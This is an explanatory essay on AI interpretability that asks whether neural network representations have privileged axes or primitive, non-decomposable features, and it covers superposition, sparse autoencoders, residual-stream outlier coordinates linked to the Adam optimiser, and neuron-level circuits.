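# Whether learned representations in AI systems have privileged, non-decomposable directions

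## How neural networks represent things as directions

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. People design its layout, and training adjusts its internal settings, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what each of the numbers it computes should stand for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of it starts from the idea that a list of numbers marks a point in a space of many dimensions, and that each property the network represents has its own direction in that space.

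Some researchers suspect that certain of these directions are privileged, meaning that they are the building blocks of everything else the network represents and have no smaller parts. To work out whether this is true, and how anyone could tell, we first need terms that distinguish several similar claims.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and often applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The most familiar of these functions, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list at one layer and one position in the input is called an activation. Where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, a single entry is called a neuron.

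Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

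h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector on arrival. Attn is the attention step, which mostly moves information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on each position by itself. Chain the layers together, and the residual stream at any depth equals the vector the token started with plus everything the layers have added so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real transformers also have.)

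*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no computing itself but lets layers exchange information. The stream is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons can write to it.

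### The same point on two sets of axes

A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point. For example, (3, 4) lies three steps east and four steps north of the origin. Rotating the axes until the first one passes through this point changes its coordinates to (5, 0), but the point itself doesn't move, and its distance from the origin is still 5.

A set of axes is called a basis, and turning the axes without stretching them is called a rotation. For example, rotating the standard axes can give new axes along the unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). On these new axes, the point (3, 4) has coordinates 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and 3 × (−0.8) + 4 × 0.6 = 0. Each coordinate is an inner product, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries. The inner product of a point with a unit vector measures how far the point extends in that vector's direction. Two vectors at right angles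 are called orthogonal, and their inner product is zero.

The point looks like a mixture of two things on the old axes and a pure case of one thing on the new ones. Geometry alone gives no reason to prefer either description, so any reason has to come from the network. The residual stream seems at first to give none, because, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out, rotating it together with all the weights that read from or write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The neurons inside an MLP block do give a reason to prefer their own axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately.

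### Features as sums of directions

Some neurons represent a single property, which is the most convenient arrangement, but many respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are a large part of why researchers shifted their attention from single neurons to directions that span many neurons.

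A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents and that can vary in strength. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of features, each written along its own direction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as a formula:

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + ... + zM(x)aM

The activation for an input x is f(x), and M is the number of features. Each a is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each z is the strength of one feature in this particular input. Peng and colleagues use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. The strengths for tennis, each of the two players, an event in England and a decisive victory would all be above zero, while those for cats or algebraic geometry would be zero.

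Only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Detecting that a headline describes a decisive victory takes a good deal of computation, and the hypothesis is only about how the network represents the result.

Much of the idea's early appeal came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is patchy. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly got 75% of such analogies right on one kind of test and fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark. A claim of linearity also depends on what one counts as the features. The survey describes work by Nanda and colleagues,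 who trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an inner product with the activation, on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. The probes were right 62–75% of the time when classifying the piece on a square as black or white, and 99% of the time when classifying it as "mine" or "yours".

The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. Lee and colleagues cite several counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which language models represent as points around a circle. They find the weak version awkward because it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, yet most work in the field relies on it.

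Writing a feature along a direction is also different from reading it back. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy" features. Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. A text about a happy cat, with both features at strength 1, gives the activation (1.6, 0.8). Its inner product with the cat direction is 1.6 instead of 1, because the happy feature contributes 0.6. Reading with a different vector from the one used for writing corrects this. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the happy direction, and its inner product with the activation is 1, the correct strength of "cat".

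### Three features in a plane

That remedy no longer works in a plane when there is a third feature. The reading vector for "cat" would have to be at right angles to both of the other features' directions, which is impossible unless those two directions lie along the same line. A network can still store more features than its space has dimensions through superposition, in which the features' directions overlap but only a few are active at once.

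Place three unit directions in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.87), a3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of the three directions have an inner product of −0.5. Suppose an input has the first feature at strength 1 and neither of the others. The activation is a1, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, which leaves the correct feature strengths of 1, 0 and 0.

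If the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and after the ReLU each active feature is read at half its true strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. An input with none of the features also gives zero, so no method of reading the activation could tell the two cases apart.

Whether the scheme works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs, and the scheme is useless.

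Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress many artificial features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When a network with two dimensions was given five features that were active most of the time, it represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active and equally important, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

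A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does, and each pair of them interferes only slightly. It is less certain whether large language models use this room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were unsure what would carry over from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature.

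### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of this kind, one would like to recover the directions from the activations alone, without a list of features in hand. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function. Out comes a list z that is much longer than h and consists mostly of zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

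ĥ = z1d1 + z2d2 + ...

The d's are the SAE's dictionary of directions. The sum has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, and the method rests on that hypothesis. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + ...)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is a penalty on activity, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser description. Ideally the penalty would count the active entries, but training works by following slopes, and a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so designers use the sum of the entries' sizes instead. This penalty pushes strengths down even where a feature is plainly present. It can also be lowered by shrinking every z and lengthening every d, which doesn't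 make the description any sparser, so designers usually fix the length of each d at one.

Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this approach to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The method doesn't label the features, so researchers look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and work out what those texts have in common, often with the help of another language model.

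Researchers can also check a dictionary without relying on the names given to its features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which replaces the real activation with the SAE's copy, lets the model continue, and compares the rise in its prediction error with the rise when the activation is replaced with zeros. A good score means that the copy preserves what the model needs, but not that the model itself computes with those particular directions. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

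### Steering and ablation

Ablation removes something from a network to see what changes. The bluntest kind replaces an activation h with zeros. A finer kind removes only a single direction d, by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, where h·d is the inner product. Steering instead adds the direction, replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. The best-known case, which Lee and colleagues include in their survey, is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened this feature, the model's text drifted towards the topic of the bridge.

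Such interventions are better evidence than a probe because they show that a direction affects behaviour, not just that it correlates with something. However, they can also affect features other than the target. In the three-spoked example, steering along a1 by an amount α lowers the readings for both other features by α/2. Ablating a1 when only the second feature is active cuts that feature's reading from 1 to 0.75. In real models, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can also change from layer to layer or from one language to another.

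Steering a model successfully along one direction doesn't show that only that direction would have worked. For example, researchers can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests along a single direction. Barez and colleagues warn that this leaves open whether the direction is the whole of how the model represents refusal or just one of several ways to control it.

### Axes, primitives and reports

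These terms separate three questions. The first is whether some axes are special, meaning that the network treats them differently from axes rotated away from them. The second is whether some features are primitive, meaning that they are parts of other representations but have no parts themselves. The third is what researchers can learn about either from a model's own reports, meaning its answers when asked what it is representing.

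Whether a direction is privileged, whether it is primitive, and whether the model has access to it are separate questions. For example, one neuron responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Its axis is privileged because a nonlinear function acts on it separately from its neighbours. That doesn't show that the neuron represents something primitive, and its responses to four unrelated things suggest otherwise. An SAE might then find a separate direction for Korean text, which we can assume is primitive. If asked during a Korean passage what it is representing, the model may well answer "Korean", but it could give that answer from the input text alone, without access to the direction.

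Experimenters can get around this by adding a concept's vector to the activations without changing the text. The results Barez and colleagues collect are mixed. Models sometimes detect such an addition, but in another study they predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they predicted that of other models. Some evidence also suggests that models can report only part of what they represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a reportable part of a model's activations within a band of its intermediate layers (discussed in Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). A model might therefore be able to report a compound feature with an everyday name but not a primitive one.

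## Whether the coordinate axes of a network are special

### What a privileged basis is

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that a network's architecture or training treats differently from rotated axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that an architecture privileges a basis by applying an operation that changes under rotation, which encourages features to line up with the axes.

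There is an exact test for whether an operation changes under rotation. Let f be a function that acts on an activation x, and let R be a rotation. If

f(Rx) = R f(x)

for every x and every R, then it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after applying f, and f favours no direction over any other. If the equation fails for some rotations, then f treats some directions differently from others.

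The effect of a ReLU depends on the choice of axes. On the original axes, a ReLU turns the point (3, −4) into (3, 0). On axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same point has coordinates (−1.4, −4.8), and a ReLU acting on those would set both to zero. If a network has to keep one feature when it is positive and drop it when it is negative, without changing anything else, the simplest way is to represent that feature along a single neuron's axis.

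Swapping neurons with one another does satisfy the equation, so the ReLU favours the set of neuron axes as a whole and no particular neuron. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares the usual tanh, a smooth function that squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, with a version that has no favoured directions:

elementwise: f(x) = (tanh x1, tanh x2, ...)

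isotropic: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. For an input of length 1.41 along an axis, both functions give an output of length 0.89. For an input of the same length along the diagonal, at (1, 1), the isotropic output still has length 0.89, but the elementwise output is (0.76, 0.76), which has length 1.08.

### Rotating the residual stream

No such function acts on the entries of the residual stream, and this is why its coordinates should be arbitrary. To see this step by step, take one MLP block without normalisation:

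n = ReLU(Wh + b)

h′ = h + Vn

The matrix W reads from the stream h, n holds the neurons' activations, and V writes the result back. Now rotate the stream, so that it holds Rh instead of h. To compensate, replace W with WRᵀ and V with RV, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The block then reads

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

because RᵀR cancels out. The neurons receive the same inputs as before and have the same activations. After the block has written its output, the stream holds

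Rh + RVn = R(h + Vn) = Rh′

which is the old result, rotated. The attention step also reads and writes through matrices, so the same substitution works there. It remains to rotate the vectors with which the tokens start and to undo the rotation in the matrix that turns the final stream into predictions. Every prediction is then exactly what it was. The neurons have no such freedom, because the ReLU sits between W and V.

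Normalisation complicates this a little. Before each block reads the stream, most transformers rescale it. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, write the common versions as one formula:

Norm(x) = γ(x − cμ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries, and σ is their root-mean-square size after any mean subtraction. The learned lists γ and β have one value for each coordinate. LayerNorm sets c to 1. RMSNorm sets c to 0 and drops β.

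Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so it doesn't affect the division by σ in RMSNorm. Stretching the axes would otherwise work as well as rotating them, but this division rules it out. Multiplying by γ scales each coordinate separately, but a reading matrix follows immediately, so one can multiply γ into that matrix before rotating. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, ..., 1), so the rotation must leave that direction in place. This makes the direction special, but it favours no coordinate because it weights them all equally.

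This argument is about what a trained model computes. Each model has infinitely many rotated copies that behave identically, and the argument doesn't show which of them training will produce.

### The outlier coordinates

In practice, training doesn't pick a basis at random. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why these outliers fall on single coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature in a random direction contributes only about 1/√1280 of its size, or 3%, to each coordinate.

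They looked at a 200-million-parameter model of this width and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60. Since the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used a more general measure, the kurtosis of the entries of an activation:

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme entries because it uses the fourth power. A vector with one large entry and 1,279 zeros has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280, while numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If features point in random directions, the residual stream should also have a kurtosis of about 3, because the entries of a random direction in a space with many dimensions closely follow a bell curve, and so do the entries of sums of such directions.

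The model's activations had much heavier tails than a bell curve. After a random rotation, their kurtosis was almost exactly 3, the value for a bell curve. A kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes matter, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, since the strengths of the features might themselves follow a bell curve.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector and so treats all directions the same. The model performed just as well, and the tails were at least as heavy.

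Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic. Computers store numbers to limited precision and lose some of it when they add large and small numbers together, so a model might work better if it keeps large features on their own coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated a finished model and adjusted its weights as in the derivation above. Its error changed much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points.

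They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for all layers, and another used a separate rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. With the shared rotation, heavy tails reappeared on the axes the layers computed in. With independent rotations, only slight tails remained. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers work on the same axes, and the model doesn't need these outliers.

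### Adam and the axes

That left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights directly against the gradient, which lists how steeply the error rises with each weight. Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope and another, v, of the squared slope, and changes the weight by

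−ηm/(√v + ε)

where η sets the size of the step and ε is a tiny constant.

Adam's path, unlike SGD's, depends on the axes on which the weights are stored. If there are two weights and the gradient is (3, 4), SGD steps back along (3, 4). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it goes back along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient has coordinates (5, 0), the direction of SGD's step stays the same, but Adam steps back along (1, 0) on the new axes, which is (0.6, 0.8) on the old ones.

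Elhage and colleagues concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had ruled out other explanations but never trained with another optimizer. Caples and Neuhaus, in a post on the forum LessWrong, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD with momentum (which averages recent gradients but doesn't depend on the axes). They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error.

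They call this conclusive. It is strong evidence that Adam makes the difference in that model, but larger experiments show that other factors matter too. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 with various optimisers, including their own, OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam rotates the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They also varied the normalisation and the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Their modified softmax lets the weights sum to less than 1, so part of the network can in effect attend to nothing.

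| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 140 |
| RMSProp (a relative of Adam) | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | modified | 380.9 |
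| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | ordinary | 323.0 |

The top five rows support the claim that Adam causes the outliers. OrthoAdam also removes them while barely worsening perplexity (a measure of prediction error), which is 26.8 against Adam's 26.6. But the outliers return when the normalisation has a separate scale for each coordinate. This still fits the rotation argument, because although those scales can be multiplied into the next matrix once the model is finished, during training they are separate weights, each tied to one coordinate.

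The bottom row is harder to explain, because the softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream rotates. In a longer training run with the ordinary softmax and OrthoAdam, the outliers were concentrated at the first token, where the kurtosis was 446, compared with about 20 elsewhere.

He et al. also attribute the outliers to a combination of normalisation and the optimiser. Optimisers that work on rotated weights reduced the outliers even in models with normalisation. So did removing the usual normalisation while keeping a version of Adam. At 7 billion parameters, this brought their variant of kurtosis down from over 600 to under 10. The result is consistent with the 2023 study, which only replaced one normaliser with another. That study showed that LayerNorm's slight dependence on the axes isn't the cause, but left open whether normalisation helps outliers grow.

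Most of this research is motivated by engineers' wish to remove outliers, which make it hard to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. *S2D* (2026), one method for doing so, treats the dominant directions as meaningful and their extreme magnitudes as artefacts of optimisation, though it relies on earlier studies for this. Changing the optimiser late may not help much. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, an optimiser that updates whole weight matrices together, in fine-tuning only, and found small differences in activation kurtosis. Similarly, Caples and Neuhaus guess that a model trained with Adam would keep its favoured axes after a switch to SGD, which does not push the model away from them.

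Kaul and colleagues observe that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, and they suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature. If they are right, training has made these axes special without making them represent anything.

### Activation functions and alignment

There is a clearer reason to expect special axes in a layer of neurons, because an elementwise function acts on each neuron directly. Changing that function can test whether training moves representations towards those axes. Bird (2025) did this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. In a typical example, the compressed layer had 24 neurons, but the network applied its tanh along 48 other directions that Bird had chosen.

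Bird then swept a narrow cone around the space and measured the share of activations inside it in each direction. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and not around the neuron axes, a pattern that was absent before training. The clustering came from the learned weights and not simply from the shape of an activation function's output, since no activation function came before the compressed layer.

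In the comparison of the two tanh functions, the elementwise version produced activations in separate clusters arranged around the axes, while the isotropic version kept them continuous. The clustering was associated with somewhat higher reconstruction error, although Bird treats that result as preliminary.

Both studies used small image networks from which Bird had removed other sources of favoured directions, such as Adam and normalisation. They show that the activation function can cause alignment, but not how much alignment it causes in a language model. They also give a reason to be careful when interpreting neat clusters, because the choice of an elementwise activation function may make a network appear to sort its inputs into a few distinct kinds even when the data vary smoothly.

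### Polysemantic neurons

Features often don't line up with individual neurons, as shown by polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If features and neurons lined up perfectly, researchers could read a network one neuron at a time. A neuron might be polysemantic for either of two geometrical reasons, which call for different remedies.

The features may simply be rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but the second neuron still responds to both, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis.

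Under superposition, a network has more features than axes, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Separating the features takes a dictionary with more directions than there are neurons, such as an SAE's. A list of a neuron's seemingly unrelated triggers isn't enough to tell whether a rotation would separate its features. The triggers may also have something in common that nobody has noticed.

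### Circuits made of neurons

A polysemantic neuron can still be a useful unit for explaining a particular computation. Arora and colleagues tested this on circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce some behaviour. Their task was subject-verb agreement. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". They used four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 others to evaluate it.

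To evaluate a circuit C, they held every unit outside it at its average activation and measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They then computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ means that every unit is held at its average. If the whole model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the fully averaged model's is 0, then the faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that averaging out the circuit itself destroys the behaviour.

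In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons scored close to perfect on both measures. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same quality, though the SAEs required extra training and leave part of each activation unexplained.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier researchers had found neurons so much worse. Previous comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the writing matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits on those coordinates were about 100 times larger, as the rotation argument would predict, since the output coordinates belong to the residual stream and no elementwise function acts on them. The rest of the gap came from the usual method of estimating each unit's importance, which averages slopes over many small changes in the unit's activation. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method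 that freezes the nonlinear parts of the network and needs a single backward calculation.

They also looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In one example they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". Weakening the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. A single neuron could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. An automatic labelling system describes this neuron as responding to the word "is" in connection with state capitals.

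This is good evidence that neurons are workable units for tracing computations, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. A circuit for verb agreement shows what its 200 neurons do in that task, and the same neurons may do quite different work elsewhere. For example, one neuron in the "Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from the capital circuits by hand, and they admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. How well neurons score on fidelity and on stability between training runs is a separate question.

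### Reading the stream by its signs

*Bag of Dims*, by Nalagatla at Amazon Web Services, makes the bolder claim that even the coordinates of the residual stream are good units as they stand. It treats each coordinate's sign as the content and its size as the confidence. To find a feature such as "animal", the method runs 50 animal words through the model, each without surrounding text, and looks for coordinates whose sign separates these words from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any new word by counting how many of those coordinates have the expected sign.

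The counts work well. Across 175 categories and four language models, their average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A trained probe improved on this by only 0.018. When Nalagatla kept only the signs of a model's final activations, the model's original top prediction for the next word stayed among the top five in 60% to 93% of cases, but it never did when the signs were shuffled. Flipping a feature's signs while the model was running suppressed the concept, whereas changes of the same size that preserved the signs had no effect.

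These results show that the standard axes are sufficient for reading features, but not that they are special, because signs would preserve most of this information on random axes too. If two vectors are at an angle θ, a random axis gives them opposite signs with probability θ/180°. With 2,560 such axes, the width of one of the models, the share of opposite signs gives the angle to within about two degrees. If a vector's entries roughly follow a bell curve, replacing each entry with its sign also leaves the vector's direction largely unchanged (the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is about 0.8). A fair test of the standard axes would repeat the counts after a random rotation and check whether they get worse.

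The features are also spread across many coordinates. In a search without labelled categories, the average feature used about 600 to 2,800 of them, depending on the model. The coordinates that mark a category in one layer hardly overlap with those that mark it in another. Such a feature is naturally described as a direction across many axes, as it already is under the linear representation hypothesis.

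### Looking for better axes

If the given axes aren't the right ones, a rotation of them may be. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compares three ways of separating two functions of a network, such as its handling of grammar and of meaning. The strictest only reorders the coordinates, so each function must have its own. The next allows any rotation. The loosest allows any invertible linear map that keeps distortion of the space within a limit, so the new axes needn't be at right angles.

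They applied this to small recurrent networks (which process an input step by step) that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. To check whether two tasks were separated, they deleted the part assigned to one task and measured the damage to both, then did the same for the other task. In a clean result, called a double dissociation, each deletion harms only the task that the deleted part was assigned to. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, selecting individual neurons already worked, scoring 0.59, and rotation raised the score to 0.73. In networks with tanh, selecting neurons by how much each task made them vary scored 0.00.

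The same pattern appeared in Swin-Base, a vision model, where they separated an image's content from its style, and in a small language model, where they separated grammar from meaning. (The study's text and its table disagree on whether this was GPT-2 XL or Pythia 410M.)

| Permitted change of axes | tanh network, dissociation score | Vision, style selectivity | Vision, content selectivity | Language, grammar score | Language, meaning score |
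|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible map | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The vision columns compare, as a ratio, how often an item's nearest neighbours share the intended property in the matching part of the space and in the other part, so 1 means no separation. The language columns show the matching part's advantage as a fraction, so 0 means no separation.

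Saha and colleagues ran deletion tests only on the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models, they looked at which items lay close together, which shows how the information is arranged but not whether the model uses it that way. Looser maps also start with an advantage, because every reordering is a rotation (if reflections count as rotations) and every rotation is an invertible map. Testing on new data corrects for only part of this advantage.

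The two studies mostly looked at different parts of networks, which helps explain why Arora and colleagues seem to find neurons good units and Saha and colleagues seem to find them bad ones. The 200 neurons lie inside MLP blocks, immediately after an elementwise function. The vision and language results come from averaged outputs near the end of the network, where there is much less reason to expect the coordinates to be special. The recurrent networks provide better evidence, because an elementwise function does act on their neurons, and whether the neurons separated the tasks depended on which function it was.

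Saha and colleagues had to decide in advance which two functions to separate. The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to find axes from the computation alone. It starts from the slopes that relate small changes in one layer to the resulting changes in the next. It uses them to choose axes for both layers so that, as far as possible, each axis in the first layer affects only a few in the second, and it discards directions that don't affect later layers. In a network that did modular arithmetic and a small image classifier, this gave sparser connections than principal components, the axes of greatest variation, but it brought no substantial improvement in language models. The method also can't find more axes than a layer has dimensions, so it can't undo superposition.

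### Special axes and primitive features

Knowing exactly which axes are special would not settle whether any feature is primitive. For example, the neuron that could switch answers from capitals to states lies on a privileged axis, and changing it alone has a large effect. But if its label is right, it responds to a particular word in a particular context, which seems to be a combination of simpler features.

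A feature can also lack smaller parts without lying on a neuron's axis. In the two-neuron layer above, this may well be true of the features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which could be the only things the layer represents. The choice of axes doesn't determine whether a feature has parts, because that depends on what counts as taking it apart.

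## What it means for a feature to be non-decomposable

Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 4) is (3, 0) + (0, 4), but it is also (1, 1) + (2, 3). The same is true of a direction a that represents a single feature, because a = b + (a − b) for any vector b. If any vectors can count as parts, then every feature has parts, and we learn nothing about the network by saying so.

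The claim that a feature can't be decomposed needs a definition of decomposition. Similarly, 7 is prime only because primes are defined in terms of products of whole numbers. It can still be written as 3 + 4 or 2 × 3.5.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) start from the same difficulty in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* and look for a rule that singles out one decomposition. There are at least four kinds of rule. The table applies them to an "Einstein" feature, which is strong when a text mentions Albert Einstein, and a "red" feature, which is strong when a text describes something as red.

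| Rule | A feature has parts if... | Einstein | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | it splits into pieces of lower dimension that vary independently or never occur together | no parts, if it has one dimension | no parts, if it has one dimension |
| Descriptive | writing it as a sum of other directions makes the whole description shorter | depends on the size of the dictionary | depends on the size of the dictionary |
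| Causal | one piece can change alone, with its own effect on behaviour | probably has parts | probably has none |
| Semantic | simpler concepts make up its meaning | has parts | has none |

### Einstein and red under the four rules

The statistical rule comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). A feature with several dimensions is reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that its coordinates split into two groups that are statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an independent pair, and dog breeds as alternatives that exclude one another.

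The definition requires each piece to have fewer dimensions than the whole, so a one-dimensional feature automatically counts as non-decomposable, whatever it means. Suppose a model has no separate Einstein direction and adds up directions for science, fame and Germany. These three vary separately across all texts, but the definition applies only to texts on which the feature is active. If the three always rise and fall together when Einstein comes up, the activations lie along one line and the feature still counts as non-decomposable.

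Red is a non-decomposable feature if it has its own direction. If a model instead arranged hues around a circle, as language models do with the days of the week, the non-decomposable feature would be the whole circle, and red would only be a position on it.

Under the descriptive rule, whether a feature is decomposable depends on what one counts as length. Suppose each mention of Einstein activates five directions in a dictionary, such as those for science and Germany. In a sample with 1,000 mentions, giving him his own direction saves 4,000 active entries but adds one direction to the dictionary. A large dictionary would therefore have a single direction for Einstein, while a small one might not. One can also try to shorten the dictionary itself. When researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of a first, it split an Einstein direction into science, Germany and other parts.

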